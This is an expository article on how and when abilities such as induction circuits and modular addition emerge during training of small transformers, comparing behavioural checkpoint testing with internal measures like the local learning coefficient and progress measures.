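# When abilities appear during the training of small transformers, and what such studies add to testing the model directly

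## The question, the 2024 dispute and the terms

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer begins training without any abilities and acquires them at different times. Early on it learns which words are common and which tend to follow which. Later it may learn to reuse a name from earlier in the same text and, if the training data is suitable, to do arithmetic. To find out when such abilities appear and what changes inside the network when they do, researchers often train a small transformer, save copies during training and study them afterwards. Small here means up to a few hundred million parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the closely studied models have fewer than ten million.

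*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives a common reason for such work: a network's internal computation can shift suddenly during training, along with its behaviour, and large models are being deployed before anyone understands these shifts well.

Studying the saved copies in this way may not add much. Researchers can test a copy directly to see whether it can do something, and a model this small has little practical use. A commenter made both points in July 2024 under Olli Järviniemi's post *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. Readers need some vocabulary to judge these points.

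### Next-token loss and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a transformer assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss at that position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's overall loss is the average over many positions. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. If it gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.11.

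Training starts from random weights. A procedure called gradient descent computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of text, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. Each update is called a step, and training even a small model takes thousands of steps.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A model's emergence point is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated test, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date an ability. If a model fails the test at step 4,000 and passes it at step 5,000, with nothing saved in between, its emergence point is step 5,000, though the ability may have arrived several hundred steps earlier. A stricter pass mark could move the emergence point. It could also differ between repeats of the same experiment, which are runs that differ only in their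 seed, the random starting point.

### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Inside the network each position in the text has its own list of numbers, a vector, which at first records little more than which token stands there and where. A stack of layers then adds information to it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. A head computes three vectors at every position: a query (what to look for), a key (what a search can match against) and a value (what to copy if the match succeeds). The share of attention that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$, or to itself, is

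$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The shares add up to one. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result (after a further multiplication by learned weights) to the vector at position $i$. The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, so a head can look back in the text and never ahead. Researchers call the numbers that the network computes for a particular text its activations. These differ from text to text, while the weights stay the same.

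Two heads in sequence can form an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, after reading A B ... A, the model should predict B.

A model can sometimes get this right without any circuit. If A is "United" and B is "States", the pair is so common in ordinary text that the weights store it as a statistic. But if a story introduces an invented character, Orla Fenwick, and "Orla" appears again two pages later, no statistic from the training data favours "Fenwick". The model has to find that name in the text, and the obvious way is to look for a position right after an earlier "Orla". A single layer of attention has trouble with this search because the vector at B's position starts out with information about B and its place in the sequence, but not about the token before it.

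The process takes two steps. First, a head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The vector at B's position then records both "B" and "preceded by A". Second, at the later A, a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions labelled "preceded by A", so it puts most of its attention on B's position. It copies B's identity, which raises the probability of B as the next token. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

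This circuit is one of the main sources of in-context learning in small models, in the sense of better prediction later in a text from using what came earlier in the same text. It also shows why the timing of an ability can be awkward to read from the outside. The later head has nothing to match until the early head exists, and the early head alone does not complete A B ... A. Half the machinery can be in place while a test of the finished ability still returns a plain failure. (The early head can have other uses in the meantime, such as predicting common three-word phrases, which gives gradient descent a reason to build it first.)

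### Behavioural checks and internal measures

A behavioural check is any test that uses only a checkpoint's inputs and outputs. Accuracy, loss and the probability given to the right answer all count, since anyone can compute them from the output probabilities. For the induction circuit, a researcher can feed the model a string of random tokens followed by a copy of it, and see whether its predictions improve on the copy. Stored word pairs don't help with random tokens, so any improvement has to come from the text itself. In doubtful cases, the rule is that a behavioural check must give the same result for any two checkpoints that give the same probabilities on every possible text, however different their weights are.

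An internal measure is any quantity computed from the weights, the activations or the loss at nearby weight values, rather than from outputs alone. One example from the same experiment is the share of a head's attention that goes from the second A to B's position. This share can differ between two checkpoints that produce the same outputs.

Loss itself is behavioural, but "the loss around the weights" refers to how the loss changes as the weights move away from their current setting. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in which each setting of the weights is a hypothesis that becomes more or less probable as data come in. These probabilities depend partly on how many settings near a good one do almost as well. Suppose the loss near its lowest point grows as $w^2$ for a single weight $w$. The settings with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum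 then form a stretch of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss grows as $w^4$ instead, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, the first stretch is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2, ten times as wide.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is roughly the exponent in this relation, which is one half in the first case and one quarter in the second. A lower LLC means that the volume of good nearby weights shrinks more slowly as the loss threshold falls, and singular learning theory treats such a solution as simpler. With $d$ weights and a bowl-shaped minimum, the exponent would be $d/2$. The *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* stresses that the low-loss regions of neural networks have flatter and stranger shapes than a bowl, so the exponent is often lower. Estimating the LLC requires evaluating the loss at many settings of the weights near the checkpoint.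 Each evaluation uses only outputs, but these come from models with different weights, so the LLC counts as an internal measure.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, describes a case in which two models that behave identically might differ in LLC. Two settings of the weights might compute the same thing although only one has self-repair, where other parts of a network make up for a damaged part. He expects the self-repairing one to have the lower LLC, since small changes to its weights disturb its behaviour less. He calls this an intuition that nobody had checked.

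Fine-tuning fits neither definition neatly. It means training a checkpoint further, usually briefly and on a narrow set of examples. This changes the weights, but the researcher judges the result by the model's outputs and doesn't need to look inside. Strictly speaking, a test after fine-tuning is a behavioural test of a new model. The researcher infers from it that the original checkpoint could be brought to show the ability with that many training steps and examples. The inference gets weaker as the fine-tuning gets longer, because enough training can create an ability that was absent before. A researcher can guard against this by giving the same fine-tuning to a much earlier checkpoint, or to a network with random weights, and checking whether it does equally well.

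In the dispute about testing, fine-tuning counts as one of the sceptic's tools because someone with no interest in the network's internals can use it. Activation patching does not count, even though it also involves examining outputs, because it requires access to the activations. It replaces some of the internal values in one run of a model with those from another run to see how the output changes.

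### The objection of July 2024

Järviniemi wrote his post as a conversation between Alice, who wants a short overview of singular learning theory, and Bob, who insists he is no expert. When Alice asks how useful the theory is in practice, Bob cites research on a toy problem about storing many features in few dimensions, a network that learns modular addition, and a transformer with 3 million parameters trained on internet text. The transformer study is *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and four others. According to Carroll, another of the six, it shows in-context learning emerging in discrete, interpretable stages.

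The commenter, who admitted to low confidence and little familiarity with the field, did not find any of this persuasive as evidence of usefulness. They argued that in all three cases researchers could have settled the relevant questions by experiment, without the theory. For the small transformer, they said that anyone who wants to know when the model becomes good at various things can check that across training, and that knowing what a transformer is good at, in this sense, does not seem very useful anyway.

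The commenter later added that the studies did show the theory making correct and non-trivial predictions, but did not show a practical use for it. The complaint was that the examples did not resemble a situation in which testing is impossible. The commenter did not claim that testing is always enough, so internal measures could still be useful where it is not. One reply conceded much of the objection, agreeing that the theory had not yet supplied deep, concrete information about a real trained model that other methods could not have supplied.

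The sceptic is clearly right that direct testing takes little compute, at least for small models. Running 50 tests on each of 100 checkpoints means 5,000 evaluations of a network with only a few million parameters. If internal measures are worth having at this size, it must be for some reason other than saving compute.

The two claims are also independent. A study could uncover facts about a 3-million-parameter model that no test would reveal and still be of no use to anyone. Or testing the model directly might be enough, and the results might still matter a great deal because larger models develop in the same way.

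### Five questions

The statement "one can simply test the model" combines several claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others, so it helps to ask four separate questions.

Whether a study reveals a fact that no behavioural check would reveal largely depends on what "no check" means. Two models may both complete A B ... A with B on ordinary text, one through an induction circuit and the other through stored word pairs. Looking inside the models would tell them apart, but so would testing them on a string of random tokens. In the strict sense, a study has to find something that cannot be detected from the outputs on any input. A weaker sense, probably more useful in practice, includes facts that would show up only on inputs nobody had a reason to try.

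Studying a model's internals might reveal an ability earlier than testing does. The two-step build of the induction circuit suggests that an internal measure could start to move while the tested ability still looks absent. To count against the sceptic, the measure has to move before the most sensitive behavioural check available does. Moving before accuracy proves little, because the probability of the right answer may rise long before that answer becomes the model's first choice. The researcher should also have chosen the measure in advance. With hundreds of internal quantities to pick from, someone who already knows when the ability arrived can nearly always find one that moved beforehand. Another participant in the thread argued that early detection matters because a very capable model might pose risks during testing or even during training, so it would help to be able to make firm statements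 about it before training ends.

One question is whether an internal measure can find changes that nobody thought to test for. Most behavioural checks require someone to name an ability first. The loss does not, because it covers everything the model predicts, so a fair comparison sets the internal measure against the loss curve as well as a list of tests. The two sides of the thread disagreed on the facts. The commenter thought that the stages in the small transformer would show up on basically any test of whether something large was changing, while Murfet pointed to stages that were "arguably not noticeable in the loss curve".

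Testing saved copies of a model shows when an ability appears, but not why. The ability may have depended on some component, on enough examples of the right kind, or merely on enough training steps. The commenter favoured the first type of explanation, in which an ability that needs several components does not improve until they are all in place. Watching one run, however closely, cannot settle the matter, because many things change at the same time and any of them might be the cause. Researchers have to alter the training run and see whether the timing changes. Behavioural checks may be enough to detect that change. If so, the sceptic is right that nobody had to look inside the model, but wrong that testing saved copies is enough.

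The fifth question, which comes from the other claim, is whether it is useful to know any of this about a small transformer. That depends partly on whether larger models acquire the same abilities by the same mechanisms and in the same order, and partly on what the knowledge is for. Predicting what a particular large model will do requires close agreement between small and large models. Murfet defended the experiments mainly as a way to validate the theory, which requires less agreement, since a small model whose stages researchers can confirm independently is good for testing whether a measuring tool works.

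## Testing checkpoints for behaviour

In July 2024, the commenter suggested checking what a model is good at throughout training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, running 91 tasks on public checkpoints from four families of language models and recording when each model first passed each task. To add anything, a study of a model's internals has to provide information that this kind of testing doesn't.

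The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, so nearly all were well above the size that counts as small here. The researchers left out the smaller models in the Pythia family because those models performed too poorly. This is a practical limit on the method, since a model with 70 million parameters may fail almost every time on tasks that suit one with 7 billion.

### The order in which abilities appear

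Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, though the Pythia runs ended at 300 billion. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, which is about right for Pythia, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple: copy a string, give the plural of a noun, translate a word into French, name a country's capital, answer a question about a short passage. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", for example, a model has to form the gerund and then capitalise it. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, and a model passes a task if it reaches 80% accuracy.

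To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence point in each and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.81 over all pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations, fact extraction and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

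The paper lists nine models but reports 45 pairs, although nine models make only 36. The other nine pairs come from a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which appears in the table of correlations but not in the list of models studied. Without those pairs the mean is 0.82, so the error doesn't affect the result.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it depends on. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If a model forms gerunds correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right about 72% of the time. It therefore passes the two simple tasks and fails the composite, even if chaining the operations takes no extra skill. All three cases in which the composite emerged before both simple tasks involve finding a first letter. The simple version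 of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word, so the simple version may just be unusually hard.

### How the pass mark changes the result

The stable order depends on how one defines passing. In an appendix Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for the nine listed models under four definitions:

| A task emerges when accuracy first reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
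|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Their explanation is that a relative mark means little for a weak model. A model that never gets above 10% on a task reaches half of its best score at 5%, when it can hardly do the task. They suggest that a fixed mark shows when the underlying computation starts to work, and that this happens in the same order across models.

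This is plausible, but another effect probably contributes. Tasks that a model never passes all go into one group at the end of its ranking. If two models fail the same hard tasks, their rankings match on those tasks even though neither model learned them. Spelling words backwards is a likely example, since accuracy on composites that involve it usually stayed at zero. Some of the agreement under fixed marks may therefore reflect which tasks are hard rather than the order in which models learn the rest. Computing the correlation only over tasks that both models eventually pass would separate the two effects.

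Some tests are also very short, with ten questions for basic arithmetic and five for one reading task. A model that can generally answer 70% of such arithmetic questions has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine right in a random set of ten, and so passing the mark too early. The stricter rule of three checkpoints in a row makes this less likely, and the correlation under that rule is still 0.79. The broad order therefore looks reliable, but the date for any single task is much less so.

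### Predicting a learning curve from internal vectors

In one part of their study, Liu and colleagues looked inside the models to find out whether a model learns two tasks at similar times if it represents them in similar ways. For each task, they ran a set of prompts, kept those that the model answered correctly, and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt in a chosen layer. (For one model, they used the outputs of 15 attention heads instead.) This gave them one vector $v$ per task.

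They then held out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from the curves of the other tasks. The method, kernel ridge regression, comes down to a weighted sum:

$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t), \qquad w = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_c$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at training step $t$, $K$ holds the similarities among the other tasks' vectors, $k_c$ holds their similarities to the held-out task's vector, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

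The formula also can't forecast accuracy, because predicting it at step $t$ requires the other tasks' accuracy at the same step, so the researcher must already have trained the model that far. The paper does not specify which checkpoint the vectors come from, but they use only correctly answered prompts, so at that checkpoint the model could already do the held-out task at least some of the time. For a task that starts near zero, that means a checkpoint after the ability has begun to appear, and probably a late one. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) is stricter, allowing a prediction of emergence to use only checkpoints whose performance on the task is still near-trivial.

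The remaining finding is that the vectors contain information about which tasks develop together. Even this is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because a squared correlation ignores errors of scale. A predicted curve with the right shape but half the height of the real one gets a perfect score. For the smallest model, Pythia-410M, the squared correlation was 0.68, although the predictions were off by an average of 19.5 percentage points of accuracy. Predicting composites in OLMo-2 13B from simple tasks alone raised the squared correlation slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but increased the average error from 10 points to 24. Most accuracy curves also rise during training, so almost any two of them will correlate. Testing a composite task directly is therefore a better way to learn how it developed.

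### Splitting an accuracy score into its parts

A well-designed test can show more than when an ability appears. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles from a game called Alchemy, in which potions change one stone into another. Each puzzle uses eight of 108 possible stones, placed at the corners of a cube, and a potion moves a stone along one edge. The model is given examples of these moves and must predict the result of a new one. The researchers withheld every example for one pair of opposite potions, then tested the model on those potions. Removing those examples splits the cube into two halves of four stones, and the right answer is always in the half without the starting stone.

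Overall accuracy rose in steps with plateaus in between. To find out what the model learned at each step, Saha and colleagues wrote the accuracy as a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{one of the eight}) \times P(\text{right half} \mid \text{one of the eight}) \times P(\text{right stone} \mid \text{right half})$$

By about the hundredth pass through the training data, the model had stopped naming stones from outside the puzzle. The third factor rose next, between passes 100 and 240, while the second stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing. The model learned to choose the correct half last, between passes 220 and 320.

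The model learned to choose the right stone within a half before it learned to choose the right half, which seems backwards. The researchers traced this to a shortcut. Every stone has a reward value, and the values of neighbouring stones follow a fixed pattern in all puzzles, so the model can identify the starting stone's three neighbours without working out the rest of the cube. Two of those three are in the wrong half, and the model's accuracy at choosing the half fell temporarily as it learned the shortcut. When the researchers replaced all the reward values with a placeholder, overall accuracy fell below 10%. The unfamiliar placeholder may have caused part of that drop, but the model clearly relied on the reward values.

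These results give a sequence of stages, a reason for their order and an identified shortcut, which is close to what people hope to get from studying internals. Yet the factors, the dip and the placeholder experiment use only inputs and outputs. Saha and colleagues also ran versions that blocked attention to the reward values, which requires access to the network. The input-output tests worked because the researchers had built the puzzle and knew its structure. Nobody has a similar breakdown ready for ordinary text.

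### Abilities that disappear again

Small models sometimes lose an ability after acquiring it, so recording only the first checkpoint that passes a test can miss a later decline. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five seeds, and tested it repeatedly during training. Most tests of word associations gave stable results, but three of the eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then declined in every seed. Accuracy fell from 74% to 24% on ending a sentence, from 87% to 66% on continuing after a modal verb such as "can", and from 89% to 64% on adjective order.

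Testing only the finished model would have shown that it was bad at ending sentences, but not that it had once been fairly good at it. Repeated testing was enough to find the collapse, and the researchers then examined the model's internals to find where it occurred. Activation patching between the peak and final checkpoints in two further seeds pointed to the first three layers, with effects of 38 and 23 percentage points. The second effect falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the attention head that mattered most differed between the two seeds. Li and Sreedhar present the result, obtained at one small scale, as a source of hypotheses.

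In-context learning can vanish too. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes transformers trained on synthetic data where the right answer could come from either examples in the context or associations stored in the weights. The models first used the context, then switched to the stored associations. Training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have shown the switch. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the eventual switch is unsurprising if memorising gives a lower loss.

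Much larger models show sharper swings. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo-3 on prompts in which an easy pattern leads to a wrong answer. One prompt lists three addition or subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern outputs 4 instead of 8. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

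The researchers ruled out several mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady over the same period. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so a strict pass mark did not cause them. Training a checkpoint for one more step changed almost nothing, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determines which prevails.

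The researchers also used their tests to pick two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on them and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 29.8% for the later one, so in this case the tests helped show which checkpoint was worth keeping.

### Jumps that come from the metric

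An ability can also seem to arrive suddenly because of how researchers score it. This criticism began with comparisons between models of different sizes, after several groups had reported "emergent abilities" that were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produced the jumps. Addition was one of their examples. Quanta Magazine reported that with new metrics, the digits in the models' answers became steadily more accurate as the models grew.

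The arithmetic applies equally to checkpoints of one model. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, given that the earlier ones were right. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{10}$, which is 11% at $p = 0.8$ and 60% at $p = 0.95$. Over the same range, the loss per token falls gradually from 0.22 to 0.05. If $p$ rises steadily during training, exact-match accuracy stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

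A fixed pass mark adds to the effect. A model needs $p$ above 0.8 to exceed 80% on one-token answers, but about 0.98 on ten-token answers. Two abilities that improve at the same rate per token will therefore have different emergence points if one has longer answers. Liu and colleagues scored all 91 tasks by exact match, so answer length could have affected the order they found. Capitalised or reversed words usually break into more tokens than ordinary words, so some of the composites may emerge late for that reason.

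*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that averaging easy and hard questions into one score can create an apparent threshold, and recommends scoring each level of difficulty separately. It also recommends continuous scores, varied prompts and a version of the test without worked examples. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can do all of this, so the criticism is mainly a reason to test more carefully.

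Several researchers have since replaced the metric, and some jumps remained. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tests BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on pairs of grammatically correct and incorrect sentences. The researchers computed $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ and $\bar p$ are the model's scores for the correct and incorrect versions, instead of counting how often the model preferred the correct one. Performance still rose abruptly during training.

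*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, scored by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three improved once the model's overall loss fell below a certain value. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but was still no better than random guessing would achieve. The models may have first learned to spread their guesses evenly, which would not show up in accuracy, and only later learned any answers.

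*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models trained on addition, replacing exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer. The results from different seeds still fell into separate clusters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further work in which sharp transitions also appear in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. The metric therefore explains some reported jumps but not others, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. A study that reports only a sudden change in accuracy has left out an easy check, which is whether the loss also changes suddenly.

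### Tasks, prompts and spacing

Even with better metrics, testing checkpoints reveals only the abilities that someone thought to test. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss curves showed no distinct transition, but one appeared when the researchers chose to count the correct and incorrect words in the model's output during training. Some of this transition may again come from the scoring, since a word is correct only if all its letters are.

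The choice of prompt matters just as much. Wen and colleagues found that performance on common sentiment and topic datasets was stable when the examples in the prompt had the right labels. When they swapped the labels, so that the model had to follow the examples rather than its usual associations, performance on the same kind of material fluctuated. A researcher who used only the standard prompts would have missed this fluctuation.

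Outputs may also fail to show why a model's behaviour changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an argument by Krakauer and colleagues that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can establish emergence in the technical sense, because that requires identifying an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. The argument partly depends on how one defines emergence, but two mechanisms can certainly produce the same score, as with the two ways of completing A B ... A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

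Widely spaced checkpoints can misdate a change or miss it altogether. If Li and Sreedhar had saved their model every 2,500 steps, the first copy after the start of training would have come after all three peaks. With OLMo-3, checkpoints 40 billion tokens apart could have shown 81% followed by 81.7% and missed the collapse to zero in between. Frequent checkpoints are much easier to store for small models. A copy of an 11.5-million-parameter model takes up about 46 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so 200 copies fit in under 10 gigabytes. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 200 copies at 16 bits per weight would need nearly 13 terabytes.

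## Internal measures that move before behaviour does

With better scoring, some sudden jumps turn out to be gradual improvements. But on certain tasks the loss also stays flat for most of training and then falls steeply, so the usual graded scores change as abruptly as accuracy. Researchers have searched inside networks during these plateaus for progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the tested ability still looks absent. Two studies of artificial tasks, from 2022 and 2023, are the usual starting points.

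### Sparse parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of $n$ random values of +1 or −1. The label is the product of the values at $k$ fixed positions, which the network has to discover from examples. With 50 values and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets.

In this task, a network that has found only two of the three positions still gets half the labels wrong, because the missing value flips the sign of the product at random. Even so, ordinary training solved the task with many kinds of network, including a small transformer, which needed batches of at least 16 examples. In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%, while the loss stayed nearly flat and then fell quickly.

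Barak and colleagues argued, partly from behaviour alone, that the networks were not trying sets of positions at random until they found the right one. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of their million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times when trained on different examples, so much of the timing depended on the starting weights.

Their explanation is a slight bias in the gradient. At the starting weights, the average gradient is larger for the relevant positions than for the others. A single batch is too noisy to reveal the difference, but the difference accumulates over many steps. Suppose a relevant weight moves by 0.01 per step in a consistent direction and by about 0.1 per step at random. After 100 steps, each kind of movement adds up to about 1. After 10,000 steps, the consistent part comes to 100 and the random part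 to only about 10. Barak and colleagues therefore tracked the largest distance that any single weight had moved from its starting value:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

The quantity $\rho_t$ grew steadily during the plateau, and its curve looked clearly different when the researchers trained a network on noise. The loss improved only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. Computing $\rho_t$ doesn't require knowing which positions matter. The researchers chose it because of their theory of the gradient, without first analysing the inside of a network that had solved the task.

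A sufficiently large test might still have detected the progress. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues derived how accuracy depends on the weights. This network divides the input into $k$ groups with one relevant position in each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. If $q$ is the chance that the relevant value outweighs the rest of its group, accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q^k$$

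With $k = 3$, raising $q$ from 0 to 0.1 lifts accuracy from 50% to only 50.05%. Accuracy is 56% at $q = 0.5$ and 86% at $q = 0.9$. Distinguishing 50.05% from guessing takes about 4 million test examples. At $q = 0.2$, accuracy is 50.4% and about 60,000 examples are enough. The researchers checked for success on 8,192 examples, which is too few for either. Random strings are very easy to generate, so larger tests are practical, and for this idealised network it is mainly tests of ordinary size that would miss the progress.

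The plateau also depends on the network. In two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units and a polynomial activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), error fell steadily from the start.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure broadly, as anything computed from the state of training that helps to predict the time remaining. By this definition, a program that checks all 19,600 sets in a fixed order has a progress measure in the number of sets it has already checked. Finding a progress measure therefore rules out blind luck, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has learned part of the solution.

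### Addition modulo 113

The best-known progress measures come from a study of grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network had four attention heads and about 226,000 weights.

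The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Every update used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch (a pass through the training data). They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The network soon answered every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

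Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into their sines and cosines. Its attention heads and the layer after them combine these using standard identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

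Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Modulo 7, the answer to 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The lowest frequency scores each candidate by $\cos(2\pi(9-c)/7)$, and the next one doubles the angle:

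| Candidate $c$ | First frequency | Second frequency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding the second widens the gap to 1.60. Extra frequencies mattered more for the network trained with modulus 113, since a single frequency can leave near-ties. That network used five, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, but with $k = 35$ it scores −0.990.

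The evidence for this algorithm is strong. Sums of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the remainder was slightly harmful noise.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of it was already there. They wrote each checkpoint's logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and defined two measures:

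- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting all the waves except a constant and those that belong to the five key frequencies. It falls as the cosine algorithm gets better.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for examples that it had memorised.

They used these measures to divide training into three phases:

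| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. During this time the network is building the cosine algorithm, but the memorised solution still adds wrong scores on unseen pairs, which outweigh the right ones. The completed algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised part. Test performance jumps when this interference goes away, after the network has already learned to add.

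A graded score can show progress that accuracy misses, but not always. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a right answer whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.45 while accuracy stays at zero because a wrong answer remains slightly more likely. The loss would show this progress, falling from 4.6 to 0.8. In the modular addition network, however, test loss was flat during circuit formation, so average log-probability on unseen pairs would have given no early warning.

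However, restricted and excluded loss depend only on the network's outputs for all 12,769 pairs, so they are not strictly internal measures. The researchers identified the key frequencies from the weights, but these frequencies also stand out in the finished network's logits. Someone could therefore have computed both measures without examining the network's internals. Still, it's hard to see why anyone would have thought to filter the outputs this way before working out the algorithm, so studying the internals led the researchers to a much better behavioural check.

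### Measures built with hindsight

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically obtain progress measures by analysing the mechanism at the end of training and then going back to earlier checkpoints. This seriously limits the measures' use for early warning, because the finished network isn't available during the run, and once it is, an ordinary test will show that it can add.

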